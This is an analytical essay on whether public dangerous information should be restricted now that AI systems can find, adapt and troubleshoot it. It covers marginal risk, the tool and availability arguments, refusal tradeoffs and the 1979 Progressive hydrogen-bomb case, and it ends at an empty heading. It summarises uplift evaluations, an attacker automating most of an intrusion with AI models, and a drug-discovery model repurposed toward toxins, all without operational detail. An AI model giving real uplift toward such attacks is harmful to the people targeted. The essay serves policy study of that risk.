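# Should Freely Available Dangerous Information Be Restricted Because AI Can Help People Misuse It?

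## What the question is and the terms it needs

Information that helps people make explosives, poisons and pathogens or break into computers has been public for decades, first in libraries, technical journals and patents and later on the internet. General-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learned from large amounts of public text, and they can find, explain and adapt this information for users. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether that ability is a reason to restrict the information. People who oppose restriction usually rely on the tool argument, that an AI system is a neutral instrument and responsibility lies with whoever misuses it, or on the availability argument, that withholding information from one source is pointless when others supply it. Their opponents answer that easier access and expert help change who can do harm.

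"Freely available" is a matter of degree. A document can be free to read but hard to find or use. It may sit in an archive that few people know about, require a chemistry degree to understand, or circulate alongside a dozen garbled copies. Sometimes every fact is public but nobody has put them together.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the standard term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the several kinds he describes, specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, can be hazardous, and so can a bare idea if a well-prepared person can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already in print. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm has countless options and must find out which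 are worth pursuing, so a pointer saves much of the search. Clumsy secrecy can backfire for the same reason, because a visible attempt to hide something shows others that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### From a document to a harmful act

To cause harm using a public document, a person has to find it, tell sound instructions from unsound ones, adapt the instructions to their money, equipment and skill, and carry them out with real materials. Failure at any of these four steps ends the attempt. The table shows how far four kinds of help go in getting a person through these steps. Its last column covers AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and work through tasks with many stages under little supervision.

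| Step | Search engine | Manual | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the material | Strong, if the user knows what to type | Gathers it in one place | Strong, even from a vague description | Strong, and needs less direction |
| Telling sound from unsound | Weak: the user compares sources | Depends on the author | Offers a verdict, sometimes a wrong one | Can test some answers on a computer |
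| Adapting it | Weak | Weak, since the text is fixed | Strong | Strong |
| Carrying it out | None | Written directions only | Advice and troubleshooting | Can do computer work itself, but seldom physical work |

AI help at the second step may be worse than no help. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes the move from search engines to AI answers as a move from navigation, where the user chooses among sources, to synthesis, where the user reads a single answer. Synthesis saves effort, but the user may no longer notice that the sources disagree. In the experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions using a plain list of links, an AI overview or a chat assistant. They got fewer answers right when the AI overview was wrong, which fits earlier findings that people tend to accept a prominently displayed answer uncritically. A wrong AI answer can mislead someone planning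 a crime in the same way.

AI systems differ most from a library in their ability to adapt the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes systems that combine and interpret complex information already on the internet and tailor advice to a particular harmful purpose. Some can troubleshoot over live video and audio.

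Producing a physical weapon is often the hardest step. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by a US Commerce Department agency, points out that making a pathogen, toxin or chemical agent takes expertise and laboratory equipment, and that design information may not be the highest barrier. Part of that expertise is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. AI systems can supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But the test measured advice, and the person who receives it still has to do the laboratory work.

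Computer attacks are different because they are carried out almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent can help with all four steps. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions.

The table relies on a distinction between information and assistance. Information is a fixed text, the same for every reader. Assistance means fitting answers to the person asking, correcting their mistakes, and doing work for them. A boiler manual is information, while a plumber who asks over the phone what colour the flame is gives assistance. Public libraries have long offered information to anyone, but assistance used to require the time of an expert, who could become suspicious and refuse. Someone who says that a chatbot's answer contains nothing new may therefore be right about the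 information but overlook the assistance.

### Where a restriction can apply

A government or company can intervene at five points. First, a court can stop something from being published with a legal order called a prior restraint, or the law can punish the publisher afterwards. Second, a developer can leave selected material out of the data it uses to train a model (data filtering). Third, the developer can control the model's answers by training it to refuse certain requests and by filtering questions and replies. Fourth, it can limit who uses the model through identity checks, account bans or access reserved for vetted organisations. Fifth, governments and suppliers can control physical materials, for instance by regulating chemicals or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

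Some of these controls work only if the developer controls access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer see how people use such a model or take back the release, that malicious users can remove its safety features, and that a single altered copy can spread to many others. They add that the largest models need substantial computing power and technical skill to run and modify, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. Data filtering still affects a downloaded model, although a user who has the missing material can try to train the model on it. Controls on physical materials work the same way wherever the instructions came from, but they do nothing against computer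 attacks.

Each of these controls also has a drawback, because most of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Security engineers look for the same software flaws as attackers do, but to repair them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that refuses all questions about cyberattacks can hamper defenders.

### Marginal risk

To weigh a restriction one needs to know how much risk the AI system adds to what would exist without it. This is its marginal risk, and in a simple form it is a product:

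Marginal risk = *N* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people who intend a given harm, *P*₁ is each person's chance of success with the AI system, *P*₀ is their chance with whatever they would have used otherwise, and *H* is the harm per success. The difference in brackets is the uplift, or how much better someone performs a task with an AI system than with other resources such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the system misleads its user.

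The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because every required step has to go right. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates it this way for cyberattacks, multiplying the probability of each stage given that the earlier stages succeeded. The same method applies to the four steps above. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year intend a certain kind of attack and each successful attack injures 10 people.

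| Invented chance of passing each step | Internet search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the material | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Telling sound from unsound | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Adapting it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Carrying it out | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All four steps | 0.009 | 0.03 |

With internet search, nine attackers succeed and injure 90 people. With the chatbot, 30 succeed and injure 300. The marginal risk of the chatbot is 1,000 × (0.03 − 0.009) × 10, or 210 injuries a year. If the chatbot improved only the first step, by making the material easier to find, it would add just 10 injuries. The marginal risk is also proportional to the chance of completing the last step, carrying out the plan. If that chance were 0.01 instead of 0.1 in both columns, the 210 injuries would fall to 21.

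The number of injuries the chatbot adds depends on what it is compared with. It adds 300 compared with an imaginary world in which nobody could succeed without it, and 210 compared with internet search. If a rival chatbot that is already free to download gives each attacker a 0.028 chance of success, the new chatbot adds only 20 compared with that rival, even though its answers and its users have not changed.

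Researchers use different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the risk when attackers make full use of AI with the risk in a world without significant use of AI. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk added beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, so their baseline includes earlier AI systems. NTIA likewise excludes risks that exist equally with search engines or with models whose parameters are already public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) shows why researchers have to state their baseline. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet, so two researchers who don't state their baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the danger of the same output.

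If the baseline includes rival AI systems, a large increase in harm can build up through releases that each add only a little. In the invented example, a series of chatbots, each adding 20 injuries to the one before, would raise the total from 90 to 300 in ten or eleven releases, and every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. This matters in practice because OpenAI, as Anterola and colleagues note, takes other developers' behaviour into account in its risk assessments through the concept of marginal risk. NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The comparison with rivals is informative for judging a single company's decision, but the comparison with search and books is better for judging whether society should restrict a kind of assistance everywhere.

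The simple formula also holds fixed the number of attempts and the harm per success, but AI might lead more people to try or make each success more destructive. Anterola and colleagues therefore let the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success all differ with and without AI. They multiply the AI-assisted harm by a factor for exposure: 1 for a model open to the public through its developer's service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for an open-weight model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each year, which matters if AI lets the same few people attack more often. Anterola and colleagues had to set the values in their cyber model largely from their own assumptions, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too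 thin to support a numerical threshold.

### What is known about expertise barriers

The answer depends largely on whether AI systems lower the expertise that an attack requires. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, find that they can. Leading models match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. With these models, novices can find and understand the relevant information faster than with internet searches alone. Underground sellers already offer ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks.

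How much AI help raises the chance of a completed biological or chemical attack remains uncertain. Some experts argue that novices still face serious obstacles in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Trials that compare AI help with internet access have given mixed results. Because laws and treaties limit what they may test, researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and nobody knows exactly how well the results carry over. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would.

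Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly helps novices. Skilled attackers are a small group whose chance of success was already fairly high. A modest uplift for novices could matter more, because there are many more of them and their chance of success starts near zero.

Since then, the evidence on computer attacks has changed quickly. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. No model released before 2026 completed all 32 steps, but two models released in April 2026 have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The results in biology are more mixed. In October, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported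 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found stronger performance on biology questions, but that the models still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

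## Two arguments: people cause misuse, and the information is already public

People often make the tool argument and the availability argument together, and OpenAI publicly used both to defend ChatGPT after the shooting at Florida State University. But the two arguments are independent. Someone can hold AI developers partly to blame for misuse and still see no point in withholding information that any library lends out, or can blame only the user and still want the information withheld.

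### The tool argument

Written out in full, the tool argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system is an instrument, and instruments are neither good nor bad in themselves.
2. Accidents aside, an instrument does harm only when a person chooses to use it harmfully.
3. Responsibility for the harm lies with the person who made that choice.
4. Restrictions should fall only on those who are responsible.
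5. Therefore, restrictions should fall on people who misuse AI systems, and not on the systems or on what they tell everyone else.

Philosophers have mostly debated whether instruments are neutral, though many people assume they are. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that a hammer doesn't care whether its owner builds a house with it or crushes a skull. Joseph Pitt's "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014) is one of the few explicit defences of neutrality. In Miller's reconstruction (*Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, 2021), Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts, but nobody can. Someone asked to point to the value in the plans of a road bridge can point only to measurements. He concludes that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only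 in the trivial sense that every human decision reflects some value.

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. A value can be present without anyone noticing it. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by never think about them. People can also identify values by asking why a feature is there. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if some of its physical features are needed for a value-laden function and have no other reasonable justification.

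Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but finds Miller's reasons unconvincing. The bench bars are easy to overlook, but an attentive person can work out what they are for, so they don't refute Pitt's demand that values be identifiable. Heyndels thinks Pitt's mistake is treating artefacts as mere physical objects. A hammer has a function as well as a weight, and historians and sociologists identify functions from ordinary evidence. Functions can change, as when people began using dynamite to kill, which by most accounts Alfred Nobel never intended. Some functions are unintended from the start, as when users found in 2009 that an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

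This dispute has limited bearing on AI. Heyndels reads Pitt as claiming that no artefact could possibly embody a moral value. On that reading, the gas chambers of the Holocaust are enough to refute the claim, but they don't show whether chatbots embody values. By Miller's test, a general-purpose chatbot doesn't embody the aim of poisoning people, because the features that let it explain toxicology have many innocent justifications. If anything, the clearest values in such a system are the ones its developer put there by training it to refuse harmful requests. The critics of neutrality do establish that responsibility can be shared. Miller points out that weapons companies and dealers appeal to the neutrality of tools to disclaim responsibility for the consequences of what they sell, and Heyndels holds that creators should answer for their artefacts.

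Another objection bears more directly on misuse. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues that a technology changes what people do by changing how much money, time or effort their options take. Morrow's example is a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York and goes to local shows because Broadway means six hours of travel. When a fast train cuts the round trip to two hours, she starts going to Broadway, although her tastes haven't changed. Industrial fishing equipment has a similar effect. Each crew gains by catching more, and together they deplete the fish stocks, although no one has a preference that deserves condemnation.

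People who look for poisons in order to use them do have such preferences, so the fishing crews are an imperfect comparison. But Morrow also models someone who is tempted to do wrong and has only a limited aversion to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dismissed employee values revenge by computer attack at 10 units. Subtracting 8 for the effort and 5 for a bad conscience leaves −3, so the employee does nothing. If an AI system cuts the effort to 2, the total becomes +3 and the employee attacks. The employee is fully to blame, but would not have attacked without the system. In the marginal-risk formula, *N*, the number of people who intend the harm, has risen by one.

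A commentary on Morrow published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that people who knowingly overfish deserve some blame, and that technology also lowers the cost of good things, such as medicines and the monitoring of agreements. Both criticisms are fair. The first changes who is to blame for overfishing but not the prediction that cheaper fishing leads to more of it. The second is a reason to count a technology's benefits along with its harms.

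#### From blame to restriction

The weakest premise is that restrictions should fall only on those who are responsible. The law often separates the question of who is to blame for a harm from the question of who can best prevent it. When a thief uses a stolen credit card, the thief is to blame, not the bank. But US law lets the cardholder dispute any charge above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They also mention commercial drones that hover in place when they reach a preset boundary, and international controls on chemicals used to make chemical weapons. Punishment alone is poor protection against an attacker who expects to die or remain anonymous.

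Defenders of the tool argument can reasonably reply that prevention, unlike punishment, burdens innocent people as well as guilty ones. Anderljung and Hazell accept that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. A question about the best ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the people who run the network. Filters on image generators can block an innocent request that mentions breast stroke but allow a violent picture that the user describes indirectly. This is partly why societies mostly find and punish crimes instead of pre-empting them.

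So innocent users have a legitimate objection to restriction, but other considerations can outweigh it. Prescription rules inconvenience millions of patients who would never poison anyone, and few people want to abolish them. A more defensible premise is that restrictions may burden innocent users only if they prevent enough harm to justify the burden. With that premise, the tool argument no longer rules out restricting AI systems.

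#### Advisers and agents

"Tool" is also a doubtful description of a system that gives advice and acts. A chatbot can tell its user which of two plans is better, and an agent can carry out much of a plan itself, as in the computer intrusion reported in November 2025. The IEET commentary argues that the idea that technology is neutral has been appealing because a human being has always conceived, made and used each technology, so there was always someone to praise or blame. The idea would lose that appeal if technology came to pursue preferences of its own. Today's agents fall in between, since a person sets the goal and the system chooses many of the steps.

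Whether an AI system is called a tool or an adviser matters less for restriction than it seems to. If it is only a tool, it has no claim of its own to be left unrestricted, and only people's interests count. If it is more like an adviser, it can be compared with human advisers, and most people would expect a chemist to stop helping a customer who has announced a plan to poison someone. Unlike a hammer, an AI system receives requests in words and can refuse some of them. No manufacturer can make a hammer that drives nails but can't injure anyone, so the only way to restrict hammers is to take them away from people. An AI developer can at least try to block only harmful requests, and the more selective a restriction is, the less it burdens innocent users.

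### The availability argument

The availability argument is that people can get the same information from other sources, so someone an AI system refuses will go elsewhere and do just as much harm. Withholding the information would then be pointless, because it would prevent no harm.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). For example, someone is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. They think it would be better if nobody did such work, but they accept because another applicant would otherwise take the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), class notes on Glover's paper, separates two easily confused excuses: that one's contribution is too small to matter, and that it makes no difference at all.

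Glover's best-known example concerns small contributions. In the version retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), 100 bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return with some moral qualms. Each lunch is 100 baked beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can perceive the difference that one bean makes, so the bandits leave believing they have done no harm, but the villagers have lost 10,000 beans and are as hungry as the week before. Glover concludes that each bandit is answerable for a share of the total harm, which here is 100 beans, or one whole lunch. A student in the Pomona class objected that real shares are often far smaller. Everyone in Los Angeles adds a little to the smog, and calling that a harm doesn't yet make it wrong.

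The bandit example is a good answer to a developer who says that a new model adds only a little risk to what other models have already added. But it doesn't refute the availability argument. A bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers with 100 more beans, whereas an applicant who turns down the laboratory job doesn't reduce the number of weapons, because someone else does the same work. A chatbot that refuses to repeat what is on a thousand websites is like the applicant.

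For cases like the laboratory job, MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures the difference a person makes as what they do minus what their replacement would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. Marginal risk applies the same rule to an AI system by counting only the risk it adds beyond the next-best source.

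The marginal risk is zero only if the next-best source is about as good, as cheap and as quick. Many household products have labels warning that they are poisonous, so a chatbot that refuses to confirm this prevents nothing and may cause harm by leaving a worried parent without an answer. In other cases the substitute is slower or worse. A person who is furious tonight may give up if the alternative is to search obscure forums and compare contradictory files, but an organised group with months to spare will not.

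The argument that the information is already public fails more clearly when the AI system gives better help than other sources do. Only another competent adviser, not a book, can replace help such as finding the mistake in a plan.

The argument that help is available elsewhere can also fail when many sources withhold it together. In the invented example, 9 of 1,000 attackers succeed with internet search and 30 succeed with a chatbot. Suppose there are five equally good chatbots. If one refuses, the attackers use the other four and 30 still succeed. If all five refuse, only 9 succeed, which is 21 fewer. Each developer can truthfully say that the help is available elsewhere, but it is available because the other four reason the same way. Kagan (2011) describes cases like this, in which the results are bad if enough people perform an act, yet no individual's choice seems to make any difference.

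Glover's idea of spirals is more useful here than asking what would happen if every developer answered such questions. Glover did not find that kind of appeal compelling, because the result depends on how one describes the act. "Answering a question about chemistry" and "answering a question about chemistry from someone who has announced a murder" lead to opposite verdicts. Spirals concern how one act influences others. For example, a political party that loses some support tends to lose more, so a single vote can matter through its influence on other voters. One developer's refusal may likewise make it easier for rivals to refuse, or for a government to require refusal. But once a sufficiently capable open-weight model is public, the other developers' agreement to withhold loses much of its effect.

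*Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (Müller, 2006) describes how the German railway operator Die Bahn tried in 2002 to get several internet services to stop hosting or linking to two magazine articles about sabotaging train lines. Google, AltaVista and Yahoo removed their links when the company's lawyers asked them to. The internet provider XS4ALL, which hosted the material, and Indymedia, which linked to copies of it, refused. Die Bahn took them to court in the Netherlands and won both cases. Copies were already circulating, so the company had little hope of erasing the articles, but it could make them harder to find.

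### The case for restricting some information

Müller defends restrictions of this kind. Most legal limits on information protect a particular person, such as the subject of a private record, the owner of a trade secret, or the victim of a libel. If that person consents to publication, the objection disappears. Müller proposes a further category, dangerous information, which nobody should spread even though no one has special rights over it. The argument starts from an extreme case in which you discover a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Using the discovery would be wrong whatever your purpose, so spreading it is also wrong unless there is some separate reason to do so. Müller admits to having no argument against a reader who ranks freedom of information above everything that using the information might destroy.

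Müller concedes that almost any information has some conceivable good use. Even knowing how to make a poison would have had one if poisoning Hitler had been the only way to remove him from power. The proposal is therefore to restrict dangerous information rather than suppress it completely. Because justified uses are rare, only a few people should have the knowledge, such as doctors who specialise in poisons and technicians who specialise in bombs. This rule is more workable than the principle it replaces, that nobody should know what nobody may use. It suits a weapon recipe, which hardly anyone needs, but not a microbiology textbook, which thousands of students need every day.

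Müller's better argument is about skill, and it uses the security expert Bruce Schneier's term "technique propagation". In Schneier's example, a few specialists who know how to cheat coin-operated telephones are a small problem for the telephone company, but the problem becomes large if one of them writes a program that lets anybody call for free, because its users need none of the specialist's knowledge. Müller adds that nuclear weapons have stayed rare because of the equipment and raw materials they require, not because the information is missing. If people could copy them like software, a terrorist group would already have used one. AI assistance spreads skill much as the telephone program spreads a technique, so the argument is stronger now than it was in 2006. It is strongest for computer attacks and weaker where materials are the main obstacle.

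The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) reached a similar view when answering a reader's question about dangerous instructions. He found the moral case for allowing a ban on publishing them overwhelmingly strong, since the public has no legitimate interest in their wide availability. But he warned that legislators must define the ban narrowly, because a government can easily use a vague law to intimidate its political opponents.

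Anderljung and Hazell ask when it makes sense to restrict what an AI system can do or who can use it, instead of limiting the damage later or punishing the culprit. They name three circumstances that favour restriction: later measures do not work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction has little effect on legitimate use. Their example of the first is nuclear weapons, which governments try to limit access to because defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation.

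Anderljung and Hazell's main AI example is the design of toxins. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. The researchers had built the program from publicly available data and software. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind an online service that blocks highly toxic results, keeps records, and lets researchers with a legitimate need apply for access. They concede that some people could train their own program, but think it is still worth reducing the number who can do harm. They also say that controls on synthesis companies and materials probably matter more, since someone with a list of toxic molecules would still have to make them.

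#### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

To compare what a restriction prevents with what it costs, Anderljung and Hazell propose a calculation that they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It is the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

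"Uses" here means legitimate uses. One sentence in the paper defines targetedness as the inverse ratio, but the formula and the examples put misuse in the numerator, so a higher figure favours restriction. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys. A result above 1 means that the harm prevented is greater than the value destroyed, not counting the cost of running the restriction.

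In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100 malicious requests and 100,000 legitimate ones. A malicious request that succeeds does 5,000 units of harm, and a legitimate answer is worth 10 units. The Value Ratio is 0.5, so the chatbot does more good than harm. A filter blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. The table shows the filter's effect under three assumptions about what refused users do next. If they find a nearly perfect substitute, a refusal removes only 1% of the request's harm or value.

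| Who finds a substitute | Harm prevented | Value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Malicious users only | 4,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |

If nobody finds a substitute, the filter is well worth having even though it refuses 25 innocent requests for every malicious one, because a misuse does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary answer does good. If only malicious users find substitutes, which is the case critics of restriction usually have in mind, the filter does more harm than good. If everyone finds substitutes, the harm prevented is again 20 times the good lost, but the net gain is only 3,800 units, and running the filter could easily cost more than that.

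The last two rows show a tension between two common complaints about refusals. One is that refusing is pointless because the answer is widely available, and the other is that it deprives researchers of help they need. If the answer really is widely available, researchers can get it elsewhere too. Both complaints can be true only if attackers have better access to substitutes than honest users do, which is sometimes the case. For instance, an employer may forbid its staff to use unvetted models that a criminal would be willing to use.

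### The case against restriction

Some people oppose restrictions on principle. Müller quotes the physicist Edward Teller, who saw no case for preferring ignorance to knowledge, "especially if the knowledge is terrible". Müller sides with Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted to limit the spread of information about nuclear weapons as far as possible. Teller's position is hard to hold without exceptions, but free inquiry has practical benefits that any restriction puts at risk. Anderljung and Hazell worry that if developers deny academics access to advanced models for fear of misuse, society will understand those models less well.

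Defenders also need to know what attackers know. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) says that, after long debate, the computer security community generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive capabilities than for only attackers to have them. Müller's select few would include security experts, but computer systems also depend on people no official list would include, such as the only technician at a small hospital.

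Restriction also gives power to whoever chooses the select few. Müller wrote in 2006 that search engines have potentially enormous power to censor, and cited research indicating that Google's French and German versions left out sites that google.com listed. An AI developer has similar power, and its omissions may be harder to detect, because a user who reads a single answer has no list of results to compare it with. Anderljung and Hazell note that restrictions often work best when developers keep the details secret, just as drivers slow down more if they don't know where the speed cameras are. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check that a filter blocks only what its developer says it does. Pogge's warning about vague bans applies to company rules as well as to laws.

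The most practical objection comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, but the text of the email is ordinary, and the attacker doesn't need to show the model the link or attachment. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. The same goes for disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones, so even a model that never stated a falsehood would be useful to a propagandist.

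Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. When a company runs the model on its own computers, Narayanan and Kapoor also favour reviewing accounts after the fact, because hundreds of questions from one user reveal more about intent than a single question.

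They allow exceptions. Models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, for example, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify consent. Even so, they think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worth the loss of some legitimate uses. This concession means that missing context makes refusal harder to justify but does not rule it out, and that refusal is acceptable where few legitimate users lose much. Refusing to give detailed weapon instructions seems acceptable on the same grounds.

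Their discussion of biological weapons has aged less well. They argued in March 2024 that the information was readily available online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing organisms in a laboratory and spreading them. AI systems can now give expert advice on some of those hard parts, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Their other point is still right: most of a would-be attacker's questions are about general biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. But an imperfect restriction can still be useful, because blocking only the most explicit requests removes some of the help. Cullen (2024) replied in a similar spirit in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

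Much therefore depends on how good the other defences are. Defences against phishing are decades old and fairly effective. A poisoning victim has no equivalent of an email scanner, so the defence has to come earlier, through controls on who can buy the poison. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place great burdens on the rest of society. For example, now that any video might be AI-generated, everyone has to change how they judge what they see online. They think that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, morally ought to bear some of the burden of the bad ones. They disagree with the tool argument on this point, although they also have doubts about restricting models.

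## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

A US federal court ruled on the availability argument in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop it, and the magazine replied that its writer had used only public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the court sided with the government and issued a prior restraint, which blocked publication for about six months.

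### How Morland found the secret

The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, suspected that secrecy about nuclear weapons mainly kept the American public from asking questions. As an example, he said in a June 1979 talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio that when Congressman Ron Dellums asked why the government was making more plutonium, the energy secretary answered that the questions themselves were classified. In 1978 the magazine hired Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, to look into the subject.

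Morland worked on the article for six months. Morland (2005) recalls reading encyclopedias, interviewing well-known physicists and touring six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components, on a $500 travel allowance. Two encyclopedias had printed incomplete drawings of the bomb. A student at one of Morland's talks supplied a clue. Later, at Los Alamos, a veteran of the wartime bomb project looked at one of the drawings and said something was missing, and Morland saw how the two drawings fitted together.

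Knoll could truthfully say that Morland had never looked at a classified document and had always introduced himself as a reporter. But some of the "public sources" were people who let slip in conversation information that no library could have supplied. The article itself, Morland's *The H-bomb Secret* (1979), also states that no description of how the weapon works had ever been made public. That is awkward for the defence that everything was already public, and both claims can be true only if the defence meant the separate pieces rather than the assembled description.

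### Secret from the moment it exists

On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government went to court on 8 March.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. It forbids anyone to disclose such data if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it allows a court to stop them. The definition does not require the data to come from the government. The government therefore took a fact about weapon design to be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". Knoll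 gave the example of two people doodling a design at a table, who would break the law if they showed the paper to anyone.

This made the case unlike that of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, when the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a leaked official history of the Vietnam War. Morland had written his article himself rather than obtaining government documents.

The government told the court that the article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. It also argued that even public information can become secret if someone draws it together and the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This synthesis claim gave the government a fallback in case somebody found the core in a library and disproved the first claim.

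### What the experts swore

The physicist Hans Bethe, the government's most impressive witness, swore that sizeable parts of the article described the essential design of the weapon. He said these concepts were not in the public literature, and he believed scientists outside the government weapons programmes did not know them. The secretaries of state and defense swore that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries.

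The physicist Theodore Postol filed two affidavits in support of the magazine, tracing concepts in the article to public documents, including an article by Bethe. More than half a dozen other scientists also gave supporting statements, including two from the Livermore weapons laboratory. According to Knoll, one scientist swore that any competent physicist could work out the same information within hours from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb.

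Other evidence suggests finding the secret was harder than that. Morland needed six months and some luck. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, had for years challenged graduate students to find it, and none had succeeded. (Rathjens later saw a draft of the article, urged the magazine not to print it, and sent it to the Department of Energy.) Physicists who already know the secret can't easily judge how long other people would need to work it out.

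DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, give a more careful estimate. The four physicists, including Postol, had reviewed the draft for the magazine and later helped with its defence. The draft contained ideas that had not occurred to them, though none had ever tried to design such a weapon. They thought that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas, and that a well-qualified research group certainly would. They also complain that many people who filed affidavits had not read the article, and that many who had were unqualified to assess it. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that the court appoint its own panel of experts, but Warren declined because a panel would only add more opinions to those on both sides.

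### Why the judge stopped the article

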